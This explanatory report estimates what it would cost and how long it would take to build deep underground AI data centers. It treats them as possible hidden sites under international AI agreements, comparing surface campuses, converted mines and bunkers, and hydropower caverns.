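# Excavation cost and build time for deep underground AI data centers

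## Why a state might put AI computers in deep rock, and what a surface site costs

An underground data center is a group of computer halls in a mine, a bunker or a purpose-dug cavern. Companies already run small ones. Interest in larger ones comes from proposals for international agreements that would limit the development of advanced AI. A state that signed such an agreement and planned to break it might put its computers in deep rock, which is among the hardest places for the other parties to see into. Whether this is practical depends mostly on how much rock crews must remove for each megawatt of computers, what the digging costs and how many years it takes.

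Few people have published direct estimates for underground AI data centers. Researchers who write about AI agreements mention underground sites without pricing them, and most published excavation costs are for power stations, mines or storage. Most figures for an underground AI site therefore have to be estimated from comparable projects, with wide margins of error.

### Why an agreement depends on finding hidden sites

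Training the most capable AI models takes many thousands of specialized chips, so researchers who study how states could verify an agreement usually start with the chips and the buildings that hold them. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to confirm that each state used its declared computers as it said and that it had no others. The second check means accounting for every known data center and ruling out secret ones. The first is worth little without it, because a state could open all its declared data centers to inspectors and train a forbidden model somewhere else.

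Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of checking. Three rely on people and can provide information about hidden sites: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The other three rely on security features inside chips or on devices that inspectors attach to them. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around these until researchers make substantial progress, and they consider satellite images a less robust supplement.

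Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, treat an unauthorized data center as a violation in itself and describe ways to evade each unilateral detection method. They suggest that a state could evade satellites and aircraft by placing the data center underground and concealing its cooling, for instance by pumping the heat into a large body of water. It could evade energy monitoring, they suggest, by placing the data center inside a power plant. They give no depth, size or price for these measures.

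A state might put AI computers in deep rock to hide them from satellites, which analysts now use to find data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that the research institute, which tracks the industry, looks for in satellite images: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes much the same features, visible at a resolution of 50 centimetres or better, and adds that smaller sites in existing buildings may not show them. Even though few owners were trying to hide their sites, Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its public database covered only 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%.

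A rock roof would hide the halls from satellite images, but not the heat they must release or the power supply they need. Digging can also reveal a site. Wasil and colleagues cite commercial satellite images in which the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, spotted new tunneling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site.

How large a hidden site must be to matter depends on the agreement. A site of about 10 megawatts could cause a strict agreement to fail, while a looser one might be threatened only by a site about as large as the biggest known AI data center. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as thousands of AI chips running for several months. One building at a campus in Abilene, Texas, has 103 megawatts for roughly 50,000 recent Nvidia chips, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. At that ratio, 5,000 chips need about 10 megawatts (derived). Epoch AI lists the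 largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts, more than 100 times as much.

### What an AI data center contains

Those megawatts are IT load, the electrical power that servers, storage and network switches draw. The whole site draws more because of cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI finds that total facility power is usually 20–50% above IT load. In Abilene, it estimates that each building with 103 megawatts of IT load draws 147 megawatts in total, about 43% more. An underground builder has to plan for both numbers, because IT load determines how many computers fit, while total power determines how much electricity must be brought in and how much heat must be removed.

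The computers stand in racks, which are cabinets of servers, and the power one rack draws is called rack density. VnExpress' *Singapore ranked world's 2nd-most expensive market for data center construction* cites the consultancy Turner & Townsend for a rise from about 3 kilowatts per rack to more than 100. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, draws about 145 kilowatts and costs about $2.6 million, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* If network switches and other shared equipment add 14% to the power, as Epoch AI assumes, a gigawatt of IT load is about 6,000 of these racks (derived). For the next generation, the chairman of the manufacturer Foxconn gives 3,557 racks for a one-gigawatt installation in Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That is about 280 kilowatts per rack, including each rack's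 share of the site's other power use (derived).

The trend toward denser racks helps anyone building in rock, where floor space is expensive. But total floor space shrinks less than rack space, because the supporting equipment does not shrink along with the racks. KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) notes that denser racks typically need larger power distribution systems, stronger floors and liquid or hybrid cooling.

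A state without access to Nvidia's chips would also need more power for the same work. Huawei's CloudMatrix384, a group of cabinets that runs as one machine, draws about 600 kilowatts. ChinaTalk calculates that a 400-megawatt site could hold at most 520 of these groups or 2,154 of the Nvidia cabinets, and that the Huawei site would do about half as much training work. A state limited to the Huawei system would therefore need room, power and cooling for roughly twice the IT load to do the same training work.

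A long chain of electrical equipment connects the grid to the racks. McKinsey's *Beyond compute* lists switchgear (the breakers and switches that route and isolate current), transformers, distribution units, cabling, backup generators, and uninterruptible power supplies, the battery systems that supply power until the generators start. The substation is outside. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) reports that the Abilene site has a 200-megawatt substation, a second one of a gigawatt, and a gas power plant beside the first two buildings. Diesel generators and gas turbines need fresh air and an exhaust, so a builder who put them underground would also have to dig ventilation shafts.

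Cooling equipment is bulky, and at a surface site nearly all the equipment for the final stage of cooling stands outdoors. Chillers take heat out of the fluid that circulates through the halls, and cooling towers or banks of fans release that heat to the air. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and Epoch AI estimates their combined capacity at about 210 megawatts. A gigawatt-class site would need several times that capacity. The operator of an underground site must carry the same amount of heat to the surface through pipes or air shafts, or release it into a river, lake or sea.

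Finally, the site needs roads in and out for as long as it operates. MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025) summarizes a McKinsey spending model that assumes owners replace their AI chips every four years. The tunnels therefore have to stay wide enough for cabinets and the occasional replacement transformer.

### Four ways to build below ground

The cheapest way to get underground space is to reuse an existing excavation. In a room-and-pillar mine, miners leave blocks of rock standing to hold up the roof, which creates a grid of open rooms that can cover a very large area. A builder who reuses one pays for leveling, roof support, waterproofing and fit-out (power, cooling, floors, racks and cabling), but must accept the mine's existing depth, room height and location.

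A disused military bunker is well protected and often has some power and ventilation, but its original owners sized it for use as a command post, storage or a shelter.

New caverns give the designer the most freedom. A cavern is a large excavated room, wider and taller than a tunnel. The strength of the rock limits its span, which is the width of roof that can stand without support in the middle. Crews usually dig caverns by drill and blast, repeating a cycle of drilling, blasting, clearing the broken rock (spoil) and supporting the rock that remains. The builder pays for every cubic metre excavated and needs somewhere to put the spoil.

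In cut-and-cover construction, crews dig an open pit, put up a fairly ordinary building in it and bury it. This avoids tunneling, but satellites can see the pit throughout construction, and only the replaced fill covers the finished roof.

Wasil and colleagues set no depth for an underground site, and no single depth would suit every purpose. Any opaque cover hides a site from cameras, but surviving an attack takes a great deal of rock, as at Fordow, the uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain. A workable definition is that a site is deep if crews reach its rooms by tunnel or shaft and undisturbed rock remains overhead. The thickness of that rock (or soil) is called the overburden. New caverns and most underground mines meet this definition. A bunker meets it only if its builders tunneled into rock. Cut-and-cover sites don't meet it, because they are dug from the surface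 and then covered.

### What a gigawatt costs on the surface

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT load. Servers and networking account for $26 billion, and the other $12 billion covers the building, its power and cooling equipment, land and utility works. The cost per gigawatt of total facility power is lower, typically $30 billion, because IT equipment uses only part of that power.

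Splitting the $12 billion further requires combining sources. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an Investing.com article on research by the brokerage Bernstein, puts generators and turbines at about 6% of total spending, transformers at 5%, and uninterruptible power supplies and cooling at 4% each. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps online notes on large computing sites, records an estimated $292 million to build one Abilene building of 482,000 square feet (about 45,000 square metres), plus $140 million to finish its interior. Over 103 megawatts, the two amounts come to $4.2 million per megawatt.

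| Item | Billion dollars per gigawatt of IT load | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | 26 | Epoch AI |
| Everything else | 12 | Epoch AI |
| of which generators and turbines | about 2.3 | derived, 6% of 38 |
| of which transformers | about 1.9 | derived, 5% of 38 |
| of which uninterruptible power supplies | about 1.5 | derived, 4% of 38 |
| of which cooling | about 1.5 | derived, 4% of 38 |
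| of which building and interior works | about 4.2 | derived from one Abilene building |
| Total | 38 | Epoch AI |

The smaller items add up to $11.4 billion, close to Epoch AI's $12 billion, but the match is partly luck. Bernstein puts all mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of spending. On $38 billion, that would use up the whole $12 billion and leave nothing for walls and a roof. The building estimate is probably accurate to within a factor of two.

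That line matters most when comparing a surface site with a cavern, because a cavern replaces the building and little else. The owner still has to buy the chips, transformers, generators and chillers. Omitting the surface building therefore saves at most a few billion dollars per gigawatt, and the cost of digging is added to nearly everything else in the table.

Other estimates of the non-chip cost are similar. KPMG finds $6.7–8.5 million per megawatt for construction in Europe and another $3.5–3.8 million for equipment that the owner supplies, roughly $10–12 million in total. But KPMG sampled ordinary cloud sites, and its construction figure excludes substations and the tenant's own fit-out. Turner & Townsend's benchmark is for air-cooled sites, and the firm adds 7–10% for liquid cooling. Building in China is much cheaper. ChinaTalk assumes $6 million per megawatt there against $10 million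 in the United States, and VnExpress reports a Turner & Townsend figure of $6.12 million per megawatt for Shanghai. The same excavation bill would therefore raise a Chinese builder's costs by a larger percentage.

Newer hardware and electricity supply could push the baseline cost up. Foxconn's figure for the newest Nvidia hardware is as much as $47 billion per gigawatt, and most of the increase comes from the racks, which cost about $9.1 million each. A state that did not want a conspicuous grid connection might build its own power plant. McKinsey's model, as MUFG reports it, includes $2.2–3.2 billion per gigawatt for generation and transmission.

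Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site in the United States costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, assuming it buys its power from the grid. Each dollar spent on servers adds 24 cents to the yearly cost, because servers wear out quickly, and each dollar spent on the facility adds 13 cents. If the owner writes off a cavern at the same rate as a building, every extra billion dollars of digging adds about $130 million a year, or 1.5% of the total (derived). A state could therefore spend several billion dollars on excavation without raising the yearly cost much, as long as it could get the chips.

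### How long a surface site takes

Abilene is a useful example because its progress is well documented. Crusoe, the developer, built the campus for Oracle, which owns the chips that OpenAI uses there. Crews began clearing land at the end of May 2024. The first building was fully running about 16 months later, by late September 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two of the eight buildings followed around November 1, 2026, 29 months after clearing began. The finished campus has 824 megawatts of IT load and computing power equal to about 1.02 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit (H100-equivalents). Epoch AI estimates that the campus cost $31.2 billion, but it calculated that figure from its standard rate per watt, so the figure does not confirm the rate.

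The Indiana campus in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) took slightly longer to build than Abilene and ended up larger. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes the fastest build, where the owner started beside an existing building and brought in gas turbines to get power quickly.

| Campus | Land clearing begins | First computers running | Close to a gigawatt of IT load |
|---|---|---|---|
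| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | 103 MW after 16 months | 824 MW after 29 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | 398 MW after 16 months | 1,037 MW after 32 months |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | 239 MW after 8 months | 946 MW after 16 months |

Epoch AI (2026) gives a median of two to two and a half years from land clearing to one gigawatt of total facility power for the sites it has followed. The IT load at that point is somewhat lower. The dates are approximate because they rest partly on satellite images taken weeks or months apart.

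Lockwood's notes allow about 11 months for construction of the first Abilene building and then four for the interior. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for the interior is similar, at 150 days from a finished roof to working computers. An underground builder would replace the construction period with digging, or with repairs to an existing mine, but would still need time for the interior. Abilene's developers also worked on several buildings at once, and W.Media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* reports a daily workforce of 7,000 at the site. A workforce that large is a problem for a secret project because every worker is a possible whistleblower.

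A slow dig also gives other sites time to pull ahead, a disadvantage that does not appear in the budget. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025 needed about 300 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, one extra year of excavation would leave a site planned to match the world's largest at less than half the size of the leader. A treaty that stopped declared sites from growing would remove most of this disadvantage, which is one reason a slow, hidden project makes more sense under such a treaty than without one.

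People disagree about how large an underground data center a state could build. Some think these sites will stay small, because the companies that have converted mines and bunkers have stopped far short of a gigawatt. Others think gigawatt sites are possible, because engineers have already dug large enough caverns for other purposes. A third view is that a determined state could build something in between, as Iran did with its enrichment plant at Fordow, and that a site of that size could be enough to break an agreement.

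## The case that underground data centers stay small: converted mines and bunkers

People who expect underground data centers to stay small can point to the record of converted mines and bunkers. Lefdal, a former mine on the west coast of Norway, had 37 megawatts of data center capacity in operation in March 2026. It appears to be the largest converted mine or bunker whose owner publishes its operating capacity, and Colossus 2 in Memphis is more than 30 times as large. Operators have run data centers in old mines since at least 2002, including during the AI building boom that produced the first gigawatt sites on the surface.

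Fadilpasic (2026), in *There's A Big Problem With Building Data Centers Underground*, an article for the technology news site BGR, describes the usual difficulties. A new underground site needs drilling, insulation, waterproofing and a shell strong enough to carry the soil above it. Adding capacity later means more drilling or blasting. Fadilpasic considers air quality the biggest difficulty, because the owner must buy expensive ventilation and humidity control to get conditions that a surface building has almost for free. Fadilpasic concludes that the idea is "far too tricky for companies to seriously consider it."

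People who sell underground space agree with much of this. In 2023 Fierce Network, a telecommunications news site, interviewed Jeff Springborn of LightEdge and Greg Cantrell of Bluebird Underground, whose companies both run data centers in American limestone mines. They said that few suitable mines are close enough to power and network connections. They added that a company could dig its own hole, but would then need a stronger shell and lose the savings that make a mine attractive. What they said carries some weight because it could hurt their sales, although they also benefit from discouraging new competitors.

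Sceptics therefore argue that underground data centers will stay small because suitable sites are scarce. Underground space is cheap only where miners or soldiers have already dug it, few of those sites have a large power supply nearby, and enlarging a site is expensive.

### What companies have built

Lefdal was an olivine mine before it became a data center in 2017. *Data mining* (2025), a feature in the trade publication DCD, places it 60 metres below sea level and 700 metres inside a mountain. One level has 14 "streets" leading off an "avenue", and the operator builds each data hall as a separate structure inside the rock.

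Lefdal's advertised capacity has always been far larger than the capacity in use. Computer Weekly's *Sustainability credentials of underground datacentre in Norway lure green investment fund* reported 10 megawatts in operation in 2020, at a site with room for 200. 3i Infrastructure, an investment company that agreed in March 2026 to buy a majority stake, gives 37 megawatts in operation and another 43 megawatts contracted and under construction. DCD's feature reports 80 megawatts in use, which equals the sum of those two figures, so it probably includes unfinished halls.

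The American sites are smaller. Iron Mountain's *Western Pennsylvania Data Center* advertises 15.5 megawatts of capacity and "nearly unlimited scalability potential" in a former limestone mine at Boyers. It is unclear how much of that capacity customers use. When Iron Mountain announced a 2.4-megawatt lease to a large software company in 2021, it described slightly more than 15 megawatts as the site's potential.

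In Kansas City, Missouri, LightEdge rents space in SubTropolis, a business park inside a limestone mine. HostingJournalist's *LightEdge Opens 60,000 Sq Ft Underground Colocation Facility in Kansas City* puts the campus beneath a layer 150 feet (46 metres) thick. The park's data center arm, SubTropolis Technology Center, lists 15 megawatts of existing capacity and says the local utility could supply more than 100. Another LightEdge site, in Lenexa, Kansas, is 125 feet (38 metres) down, according to Baxtel's *Lightedge*. Bluebird's data center in Springfield, Missouri, has 6 megawatts of backup generators, according to Converge Digest.

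The newest conversion is in Italy, where Trentino DataMine, a partnership between the University of Trento and several companies, opened a data center called Intacture in 2026. It is about 100 metres down in a working dolomite mine, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Intacture*. Its planned maximum is 5 megawatts.

Military sites offer less room. TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers* describes Green Mountain's site at Rennesøy, Norway, a former ammunition store with six halls, each containing two-story concrete buildings. In Stockholm, the internet provider Bahnhof runs Pionen, a small data center in a former civil-defence bunker beneath about 30 metres of granite.

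Oracle's data center in Jerusalem, which often appears in lists of underground sites, is closer to a very deep basement. DCD reports that its four floors reach 50 metres below ground, under five levels of parking and a 17-story building. It has no undisturbed rock overhead, so it does not count as deep in the sense used for a hidden site. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, tunneled into a hill in Guizhou province to house servers, so at least one company thought new tunnels were worth digging.

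| Site | Depth | Floor area | Power in operation | Power available or planned | Price | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lefdal, Norway | 60 m below sea level | 120,000 m² | 37 MW | 80 MW including contracts; 400 MW in long-term plans | Not stated | 2017, two years after announcement |
| Green Mountain, Norway | Not stated | Six halls | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 2013 |
| Iron Mountain, Pennsylvania | 67 m | 30,700 m² | Not stated | 15.5 MW | Not stated | Not stated |
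| LightEdge, Kansas City | 46 m | 5,600 m² | Not stated | 15 MW at the campus; utility could supply 100 MW or more | $60 million | 2014 |
| LightEdge, Lenexa | 38 m | 9,500 m² | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 2007 |
| Bluebird, Missouri | 26 m | 7,400 m², of which 2,700 m² for racks | Not stated | 6 MW of generators | $11.5 million for one expansion | 2002 |
| Intacture, Italy | About 100 m | Not stated | Not stated | 5 MW | €50.2 million | 2026, after less than two and a half years of work |
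| Oracle, Jerusalem | 50 m | 14,000 m² | Not stated | Not stated | 1 billion shekels | 2021, the year work began |

Only Lefdal's owner reports power in operation separately from power for sale, but its 37-megawatt figure is the capacity of finished halls, and the computers inside may draw less.

Most of these builders did no excavation, so their opening dates are a poor guide to how long it takes. Oracle's speed suggests that its pit already existed. Intacture's timeline is more informative. ECOticias' *An active mine in the Italian Alps* (2026) reports that the main works took just under two and a half years, for a site with a twentieth of the power of one Abilene building. At Lefdal, where the common systems are in place, a new customer typically waits 12 months from signing a contract to moving in.

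### What a conversion costs per megawatt

Three of these projects have both a price and some measure of power. UBS Asset Management, which lent money to Lefdal, claimed in 2021 that the site's construction cost per megawatt was 30–50% below the industry standard. Applying that discount to KPMG's European range of $6.7–8.5 million per megawatt gives a rough estimate of $3.4–6.0 million for Lefdal.

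| Site | Basis | Cost per megawatt (derived) | Main weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intacture | €50.2 million over 5 MW | About €10 million | The 5 MW is a maximum after expansion, and the price includes an innovation hub |
| LightEdge, Kansas City | $60 million over 15 MW | At least $4 million | LightEdge may have only part of the campus's supply |
| Bluebird expansion | $11.5 million over one extra 2 MW generator | At least $5.8 million | Generator capacity is larger than IT load |
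| Lefdal | Lender's discount applied to KPMG's range | $3.4–6.0 million | The lender's baseline is unknown, and KPMG's figures are five years newer |

All four figures exclude excavation. Miners dug these rooms to sell the rock, and the data center builder paid for the space through rent or a purchase price, if at all. The figures therefore cover only equipping a finished space, and a state that dug its own would also have to pay for the digging. Judging by their descriptions, the figures also appear to exclude the AI chips.

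Intacture is no cheaper than a surface site. It costs €10 million (about $11.6 million) per megawatt, near the top of KPMG's range for an ordinary European site with its equipment. Its small size is probably part of the reason, since access roads, fire protection and a grid connection cost nearly as much for 5 megawatts as for 20. The University of Trento's *Intacture, the Natural Home of Data* (2024) says the budget also covers the innovation hub, but doesn't give the hub's cost separately.

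The American figures are lower, but they are older and come from sites for ordinary business computers, which need less cooling equipment per rack than AI systems. Globes' *Oracle to open Israel data center this summer* reported a price of 1 billion shekels, roughly $310 million at 2021 exchange rates, or about $22,000 per square metre of floor (derived). That price cannot be converted to a cost per megawatt without a power figure. Bluebird paid about $10,800 per square metre of added rack space.

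Some larger claimed savings and prices reflect more than construction costs. In its slides, Lefdal Mine Datacenter promises costs 50–60% below those of other European suppliers, but it attributes the difference partly to cheap Norwegian electricity and efficient cooling. Alliance News' *IN BRIEF* (2026) put the completed investment in Lefdal at €263 million, but that purchase included long customer contracts and several empty mine levels as well as the working halls.

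Springborn told Fierce Network that LightEdge could put up a shell in a mine cheaply in about 90 days, while a tornado-proof building on the surface costs around $600 per square foot. Lockwood's notes imply almost exactly the same cost per square foot for the first Abilene buildings, or $2.8 million per megawatt (derived). UBS's discount implies a similar saving of $2.0–4.3 million per megawatt. A free mine would therefore take perhaps 5–11% off Epoch AI's figure of $38 million per megawatt for a complete site.

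### What an old mine or bunker limits

Removing a pillar from a room-and-pillar mine risks bringing the roof down, so the halls, racks, pipes and cables have to follow the miners' layout.

Pillars also explain why the roomiest mines tend to be shallow. If rooms and square pillars are both 10 metres wide, the pillars cover a quarter of the area, so each square metre of pillar carries the weight of the rock above four square metres. For rock weighing 2.6 tonnes per cubic metre, that load is about 700 tonnes at the 67-metre depth of Iron Mountain's mine and about 5,200 tonnes at 500 metres (both derived). The higher load is near the limit for many limestone pillars, so miners at such depths have to leave more rock standing, which leaves less floor for a later conversion. The American mines that house data centers are only 26 to 67 metres down, which limits their protection against attack.

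Machinery takes up much of the floor. According to Mission Critical, Bluebird's expansion plans set aside 22,300 of the site's 80,000 square feet, or 28%, for racks and the rest for mechanical and electrical systems.

Ceiling height varies widely. Where the roof is low, pipes and cable trays take up headroom that the racks need, and the owner cannot stack floors. Data Center Map's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter* lists Lefdal's roof height as 19 metres, enough for several floors.

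How wet a mine is depends on its geology. TechTarget warns that high humidity endangers equipment and that controlling it takes energy. In Newswav's *Take a look inside Europe’s first underground mine*, the head of Italy's association of internet providers says that people think of mines as too humid for computers, but that Intacture works because its dolomite is completely dry. Cantrell describes Bluebird's limestone as nearly constant in temperature and humidity all year. A builder with a choice of mines can avoid the wet ones, but this leaves fewer sites on an already short list.

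Fadilpasic's objection about air is strong for air-cooled computers, because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat. Removing one megawatt of heat with air that warms by 10°C takes about 83 cubic metres of air per second. For 100 megawatts, with air moving at 10 metres per second, the shafts would need a combined cross-section of about 830 square metres in each direction. Water that warms by the same amount can carry the same 100 megawatts at 2.4 cubic metres per second, which fits in one or two large pipes (all figures derived).

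Liquid-cooled AI racks therefore remove most of the ventilation problem. Lefdal offers air cooling up to 50 kilowatts per rack and liquid cooling up to 300, and transfers the heat to cold fjord water. Staff need much less air than air-cooled racks do. Diesel exhaust remains a nuisance, and Digital Engineering 24/7 lists it among the obstacles to a plan to put data centers in caverns under Hong Kong.

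Sceptics could make more of the problem of removing heat. Iron Mountain cools its Pennsylvania site with a lake inside the mine. The company gives the lake's area as 100 acres, while the U.S. Department of Energy's *Iron Mountain Data Centers* gives 35. Assuming an average depth of 3 metres, 100 megawatts would warm the lake by about 2 to 5°C per day unless the heat escaped into the rock or to the surface (derived). The lake would then soon be too warm to use for cooling. An inland mine that works well at 15 megawatts may need conspicuous cooling towers at 100. Lefdal avoids this problem only because it lies next to a fjord more than 500 metres deep.

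TechTarget notes that underground sites usually have few entrances, which slows construction, maintenance and emergency evacuation. This is a greater problem in bunkers than in mines, because miners needed room for heavy vehicles. Trucks can drive all the way into Lefdal, and Iron Mountain's loading docks take 53-foot trailers.

Future AI equipment will be harder to move. Mats Andersson, Lefdal's chief commercial officer, told DCD that within three or four years computers may arrive as single units 6 metres long and 3 metres wide, weighing 35,000 pounds (about 16 tonnes). Lefdal is planning wider doors and stronger floors for them. A mine can probably adapt to loads of that size, but a builder might have to cut a new entrance into a bunker with blast doors and sharp corners.

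Mines and bunkers differ most in how easily they can expand. TechTarget says that enlarging an underground data center is often not feasible unless its designers planned for it, because blasting could cause a cave-in. This seriously limits a bunker, which ends at its concrete walls or rock face. A large mine usually has the next hall already excavated. SubTropolis Technology Center offers millions of square feet within 90 days, and Lefdal's operator expands by equipping empty rooms.

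### Whether rock or demand keeps these sites small

A shortage of space isn't holding these sites back, because their operators have used only a small part of the mines. Bluebird's 80,000 square feet is about 3% of the leasable space that Missouri Partnership's *Data Center Company Expands Underground In Missouri* gives for the Springfield mine. Iron Mountain's 330,000 square feet is about 2.4% of its 315-acre campus (both percentages are derived). Some of the remainder holds warehouses, archives or pillars, but a government that wanted the space could move the archives. At Lefdal, 3i Infrastructure says that data centers use one of six mine levels.

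These sites have expanded as customer demand grew. Bluebird's data center had only 13,500 square feet when the Springfield News-Leader (2015) reported that it was full and that the company would more than double its size. Customers were mostly government, healthcare and financial organizations that wanted a safe place for modest amounts of equipment. Data Center Knowledge called the underground business a niche within the industry.

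Underground AI computing has also been small in scale. The best-known AI machine at Lefdal is Olivia, which HPE (2025) describes as Norway's most powerful supercomputer. It has 304 Nvidia GPUs and draws 219 kilowatts, less than the 300 kilowatts Lefdal can cool in a single rack.

Norway's surface data centers have the same cheap hydropower as Lefdal but don't have to be built inside rock. Epoch AI lists one Norwegian AI site, used by the cloud company CoreWeave, at 42 megawatts, and it took about 18 months to build. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects 92 megawatts for another by the end of 2026. Lefdal, with 37 megawatts running and 80 under contract, is not unusually small for Norway. It is smaller than the gigawatt campuses at least as much because of where AI companies have chosen to build as because it is in a mine.

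Those companies have not moved underground because the savings are too small. At Epoch AI's yearly rates, a saving of $2.8 million per megawatt is worth about $360,000 a year. That is roughly 4% of what it costs to own and run the megawatt, or the cost of 16 days of operation (derived). A developer would lose the benefit if the mine delayed the project by a few weeks. A state trying to hide a site would weigh this differently, because it would be paying for concealment. Cantrell told Fierce Network that an underground site's cooling and power equipment does not show up on Google Maps. Fadilpasic also makes an exception where security matters more than price, and mentions that the United Arab Emirates has considered burying some data centers because of Iranian attacks.

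Lefdal's plans give the best indication of how large a conversion could get. DCD's feature reports 80 megawatts for the first phase, 120 for the second and, the operator hopes, 200 for a third on another level. The total of 400 megawatts is five times the capacity now running or under contract. The mine might hold more. An earlier DCD report counts 75 underground halls, and the operator now builds data halls of 10 to 15 megawatts each. If each of the 75 could hold that much, the mine's capacity would be 750 to 1,125 megawatts (derived). That upper limit is probably too high, because some halls must hold transformers and cooling equipment, and the operator plans only 80 megawatts for a level with 14 streets.

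Lefdal runs out of power before it runs out of floor space. It had 20 megawatts of grid capacity until April 2023, when a new connection raised it to 80, according to BeBeez, a business news site. Its two supplies could each grow to 200 megawatts. Lefdal guarantees that total power will be no more than 15% above IT load, so one supply could support about 174 megawatts of computers with the other in reserve, or both could support about 348 with no reserve (derived). The full 400-megawatt plan would need a larger connection. The surrounding region has up to a gigawatt of hydro and wind power, which other users also need.

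The equipment would also take up a lot of space underground. A gigawatt of IT load would need nearly 40 of Lefdal's 30-megawatt transformers, which stand in their own halls, and more than 130 of its 7.5-megawatt heat exchangers (both derived). One level now has 12 heat exchangers. Ordinary engineering could provide all of this, but it would cost money and take up space that a count of empty halls does not account for.

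Lefdal's slow growth is better evidence for the sceptics than its size. The site grew from 10 megawatts in 2020 to 37 in early 2026, or about 5 megawatts a year, while Abilene reached 824 megawatts in 29 months. Much of the delay came from waiting for customers, which a government would not have to do. Growth is also speeding up, since the 43 megawatts now under construction are more than Lefdal built in its first nine years.

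If the 80 megawatts already under contract at Lefdal all powered AI chips as efficient as Abilene's, the site would have the computing power of about 99,000 H100s (derived). A strict arms-control agreement could fail because of a site an eighth of that size. The commercial record supports only a narrower claim, that converted bunkers are likely to stay small, while large converted mines can probably reach a few hundred megawatts if they have a strong grid connection and deep water beside them. Few mines have both, and inspectors could find many of the candidates on existing maps. A state that wanted a gigawatt, or a location of its own choosing, would probably have to excavate a new site.

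## The case that gigawatt halls can be built: large caverns dug for other purposes

Hydropower companies have already dug more space in rock than a gigawatt data center would probably need. At Baihetan, on the Jinsha River in southwest China, crews removed about 25 million cubic metres of rock for a station that generates 16 gigawatts. Builders have also dug large caverns for oil storage, physics laboratories and military bases. People who think a gigawatt AI site could be built underground can therefore argue that the digging would be ordinary heavy engineering, and that companies haven't dug caverns this large for computers only because surface sites are cheaper and faster to build.

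Hardly anyone has made this argument in print. The Renaissance System, a company founded in 2026, advertises an underground design for up to 1,000 megawatts but has not built one. The Norwegian Tunnelling Society's *The Principles of Norwegian Tunnelling* (2017) argues more generally that Norway's skill underground comes less from favourable ground than from 300 years of practice, starting in mines. The society represents the tunnelling industry, so it has an interest in promoting that skill, and it was not writing about AI. The argument that computer halls can be built underground because power stations have been is an inference from precedents, as is the arithmetic that supports it.

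### Power stations inside mountains

Baihetan has eight 1,000-megawatt generators inside the mountain on each side of the river. Zhang (2024), in *The Baihetan Hydropower Station Project in Jinsha River*, counts 364 underground caverns. Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Key technical innovations in the construction of Baihetan Hydropower Station Project*, give a combined length of about 217 kilometres for the tunnels, shafts and caverns. The two main halls are each 438 metres long, 34 metres wide and 88.7 metres high.

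These halls are deep underground. *A case study on the stability of a big underground powerhouse cavern* reports 260 to 330 metres of rock above the left-bank hall, about five times as much as there is above Iron Mountain's data center in Pennsylvania. Crews dug the hall in ten layers between 2014 and 2018, but the whole project took about 12 years. Preparations began in October 2010, the first generators started in June 2021, and the last were running by December 2022.

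The best-documented Western example is an older one, the LG-2 station in northwestern Quebec, which Hamel and Nixon (1978) describe in *Excavation of World's Largest Underground Powerhouse*. The station has 16 generators of 333 megawatts each, or about 5.3 gigawatts. Crews removed 2.79 million cubic metres of rock for its powerhouse. Hamel and Nixon call the problems of organization and logistics at such a remote site formidable.

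Smaller stations of this type are common. The Norwegian Tunnelling Society counts many hundreds of caverns for power stations and transformers in Norway alone. In China, crews recently finished digging a hall for the 1,200-megawatt Lianghekou pumped storage station. Water Power Magazine's *Lianghekou pumped storage project marks major construction milestones* describes the hall as nearly 200 metres long, 60 metres high and about 500 metres below ground.

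Baihetan's two main halls have a combined volume of about 2.6 million cubic metres, only roughly a tenth of the rock that crews removed (derived). Much of the rest came from tunnels that carry the river to and from the turbines. A data center would not need water tunnels of that size, but it would need its own tunnels for access, cables, cooling and air.

### How a turbine hall differs from a computer hall

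Baihetan shows that many gigawatts of electrical equipment can operate inside a mountain. Wang and Zhang report that each turbine and generator together stand 50 metres high and weigh more than 8,000 tonnes. The builders installed them with 1,300-tonne bridge cranes, which Tan lists among the station's equipment in *Key and difficult problems and countermeasures of Baihetan hydropower station dam operational*. The heaviest computer units that Lefdal expects are far lighter, at about 16 tonnes. Baihetan's transformers are also underground, in a cavern beside the main hall that is 21 metres wide and 39.5 metres high (Zu, Tao and Wang, 2025, *Deciphering the Time-Dependent Deformation and Failure Mechanism of the Large Underground Powerhouse*).

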